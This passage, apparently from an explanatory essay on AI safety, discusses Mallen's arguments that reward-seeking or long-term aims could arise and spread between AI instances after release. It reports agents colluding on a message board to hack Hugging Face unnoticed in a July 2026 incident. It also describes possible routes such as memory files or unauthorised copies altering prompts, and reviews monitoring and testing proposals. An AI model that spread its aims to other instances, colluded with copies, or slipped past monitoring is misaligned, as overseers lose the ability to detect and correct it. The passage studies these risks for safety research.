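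An AI of this kind should at least be easier to catch, because it doesn't care about later episodes and so has no reason to behave well just to stay in use. Mallen suggests offering a model open control over its own training reward, in an isolated setting, to see whether the model takes it. An AI with long-term aims would refuse, to avoid being detected. He also expects a reward-seeking model to report misconduct by another copy of itself if reporting earns a reward, which would make many handovers between episodes fail.

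The July 2026 incident is fairly strong evidence that separate runs can cooperate when they want the same kind of thing. No agent had to promise another a share of anything. But the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were mostly trying to pass their own tests, so helping the group also helped them, and none had to accept a serious loss so that another instance could gain power. The incident also can't be used to tell whether the agents wanted reward itself or were just very persistent about a task, and Mallen's predictions differ between the two.

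### Aims that spread after release

Mallen's second argument does not assume that a model's aims stay as they were when its developer tested it. A model might behave well almost everywhere and pick up a harmful long-term aim only in some rare situation that arises in real use, perhaps during an unusually ambitious task. Tests before release would miss it. An agent with a long-term aim has a reason to pass it on that an agent whose aim ends with the run lacks, because more agents with the long-term aim can do more to achieve it. So if both kinds of aim arise, the long-term kind should gradually prevail. It would spread through ordinary channels such as memory files, shared code, messages and public posts, or in a worse case through an unauthorised copy that alters other instances' prompts.

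He considers this the most plausible near-term route to a model that is misaligned nearly everywhere, though still unlikely with current models. It requires less of the AI than the classic deception scenario, in which a model has to hide its aim throughout training and testing. His example of a trait that spread during use is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time in 2025 called itself MechaHitler on the social network X.

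Anthropic discussed this possibility in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. It argued that a model would have to plan carefully to get around the company's monitoring, and that Mythos Preview did not usually show that much care or strategic skill. Mallen largely agrees about that model, but he says this argument will stop holding, probably soon, as models improve at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic will then need another argument, and he doubts two of the candidates. The first is that earlier models did not spread aims in this way, but that is weaker evidence about a more capable successor. The second is that Anthropic would catch the first clumsy attempts, but an agent might make no attempt until it had a good opportunity.

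The July incident is relevant to the reply because agents that plan badly can still go unnoticed if nobody is watching where they work. The agents wrote openly to one another on a message board, yet OpenAI did not know they were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of the company's report. However, OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards for that test, so the incident is only indirect evidence about how soon Anthropic would notice something similar. No agent in the test carried out a patient plan to deceive its developer, and Anthropic's argument is about the ability to do that.

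The incident supports part of Mallen's case about the spread of aims. Agents could influence each other through the message board, and at least one dropped its objections because of a message there. But most agents seem to have had their motive before they came to the board, which looks more like a shared trigger than like agents passing the motive to one another. The aim was also narrow, and no agent is known to have carried it into unrelated work. Still, an investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

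### Testing for it

If aims can change after release, a test before release is not enough. Mallen wants companies to list spread between instances as a separate danger in their risk reports, and to assess how stable a model's motives are over its whole deployment. Wang and colleagues' test covers one part of this by measuring whether a model continues misconduct that is already in its context. A project with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute is extending the idea to other channels, including context summaries, memory files, shared code, messages from other agents and web pages.

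Das and colleagues would rather check an agent's actions just before it takes them. When an agent is about to delete a folder, for example, a separate system would check whether its current task gives it a reason to, wherever the idea came from. They also suggest training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider. No one has yet published a test of either idea, and a capable agent might learn to supply a convincing reason for its action.

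Wang and colleagues identified a weakness in their own test that applies to all tests of this kind. Some models can detect that a researcher inserted the history they are given, especially when its style differs from their own. The two-run design avoids much of this problem because the first run actually writes the note that the second run reads.
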